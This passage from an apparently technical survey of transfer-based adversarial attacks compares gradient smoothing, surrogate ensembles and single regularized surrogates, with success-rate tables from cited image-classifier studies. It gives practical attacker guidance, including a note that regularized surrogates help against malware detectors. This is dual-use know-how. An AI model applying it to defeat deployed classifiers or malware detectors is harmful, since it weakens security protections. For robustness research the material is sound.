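An attacker with only one surrogate can average its gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Noise Reduced Gradient* (2018) is an early version of this idea. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, give a common form of it, in which each step of the attack uses

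ḡ = (1/N) Σ ∇ℓ(x + pᵢ),

where the N noise vectors pᵢ have components drawn evenly from between −ζ and ζ. This average estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which at each point equals the mean of the original loss over the surrounding region.

The smoothing can have the same effect as regularization. In the earlier example, the attack got stuck on a flexible surrogate with the loss −1 + t + sin(4t). Averaging over noise between −ζ and ζ multiplies the height of the wave by sin(4ζ)/(4ζ). With ζ = 0.65, the wave shrinks to a fifth of its height, as it did in the regularized surrogate, and the attack no longer stops at the first peak.

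If a surrogate's gradient has the same error throughout the region around an input, only other models can cancel it. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input doesn't help. A linear surrogate, for example, has the same gradient everywhere, so the average equals the gradient the attacker started with.

Smoothing greatly improves transfer on image networks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the momentum attack fooled the twelve other targets on 33% of images on average. VMI-FGSM, which adds a neighbourhood average to the same attack, raised this to 49%. Niu and colleagues argue that averaging over random samples may lead to a flat region where the loss isn't very high. Their version moves each sample in the direction of the previous sample's gradient, with a random step length, so that the search keeps increasing the loss.

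Adding surrogates may use computing time better than adding copies of the input. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, PGN with four surrogates and 20 copies of the input reached a mean success rate of 92.9% and needed at least 80 gradients per step. The ordinary momentum attack with 20 surrogates reached 93.2% with 20 gradients per step.

### One regularized surrogate or many ordinary ones

Demontis and colleagues suggest that attacking one strongly regularized surrogate has an effect similar to attacking an ensemble, at a lower computational cost. They ran no ensemble attacks to check this, but their published alignments on the digits allow an estimate. For each complex surrogate, the alignment between two copies trained on separate data gives c, and the mean alignment with the ten targets gives R̄. The formula for R_k then predicts how well an average of such copies would align:

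| Surrogate | One complex | Four complex | Unlimited complex | One simple | Complex copies needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.60 | About 26 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 3 |
| Ridge | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 7 |
| RBF SVM | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 7 |
| Neural network | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3 |

The figure for the linear SVM could be anywhere from about 18 to 45 because of rounding. The formula is approximate for the RBF SVM and the neural network because alignment varies from one input to the next.

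These estimates support the suggestion for small ensembles. One simple surrogate performs as well as three to seven complex ones, and as well as many more for the linear SVM. It also needs much less data, since the calculation assumes that every copy has its own 5,900 training images. But a large enough ensemble does better in every row, and a mixture of learning algorithms might do better still, because its members' errors should be less correlated.

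The argument that regularization saves computing time is weaker for attacks on image networks. An attacker can download ordinary ImageNet networks for free, but may have to train a regularized one. Yang and colleagues needed about six minutes to attack 1,000 images with four surrogates per step, so using all 20 would take about half an hour. Training a single ImageNet network usually takes far longer. Regularization saves time where good public models don't exist, as for many malware detectors, or where the attacker has a very large number of inputs to alter.

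On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues compared a single well-trained surrogate with an ensemble of ordinary ones, which they collected from one network during LGV's extra training. In targeted attacks on DenseNet121 at 4/255, a standard surrogate succeeded on 36% of images, the LGV ensemble built from it on 53%, and a single surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty on 65%. Because the ensemble's members all came from the same network, they probably shared many errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the single surrogate would beat 20 networks with different architectures.

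### When more models make a good surrogate worse

Zhang and colleagues also applied LGV to surrogates that were already good. Starting from the one trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty, they collected neighbouring models by three kinds of further training. These are the untargeted success rates at 4/255:

| Surrogates | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original surrogate alone | 81.2% | 70.2% | 91.3% |
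| Neighbours from ordinary training | 73.8% | 61.1% | 88.3% |
| Neighbours from SAM | 82.5% | 71.2% | 93.0% |
| Neighbours from SAM and the Jacobian penalty | 83.8% | 72.9% | 93.7% |

Ordinary training at a high learning rate moved the network away from the weights that had made it a good surrogate, and averaging over the resulting models didn't make up for this. Neighbouring models that kept the same kind of regularization helped by only 2 or 3 points.

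The formula for R_k suggests why the gain is so small and so easily turned into a loss. Neighbouring models are likely to have similar gradients. If their mean cosine with each other were 0.8, averaging any number of them would improve alignment by a factor of at most 1/√0.8, or about 1.12. A fall of more than about 11% in the members' own alignment would outweigh that gain.

Fenaux and colleagues found that the same further training can help a surrogate that starts out too robust. Before adding the neighbours, an attacker should therefore compare them with the original surrogate on stand-in targets.
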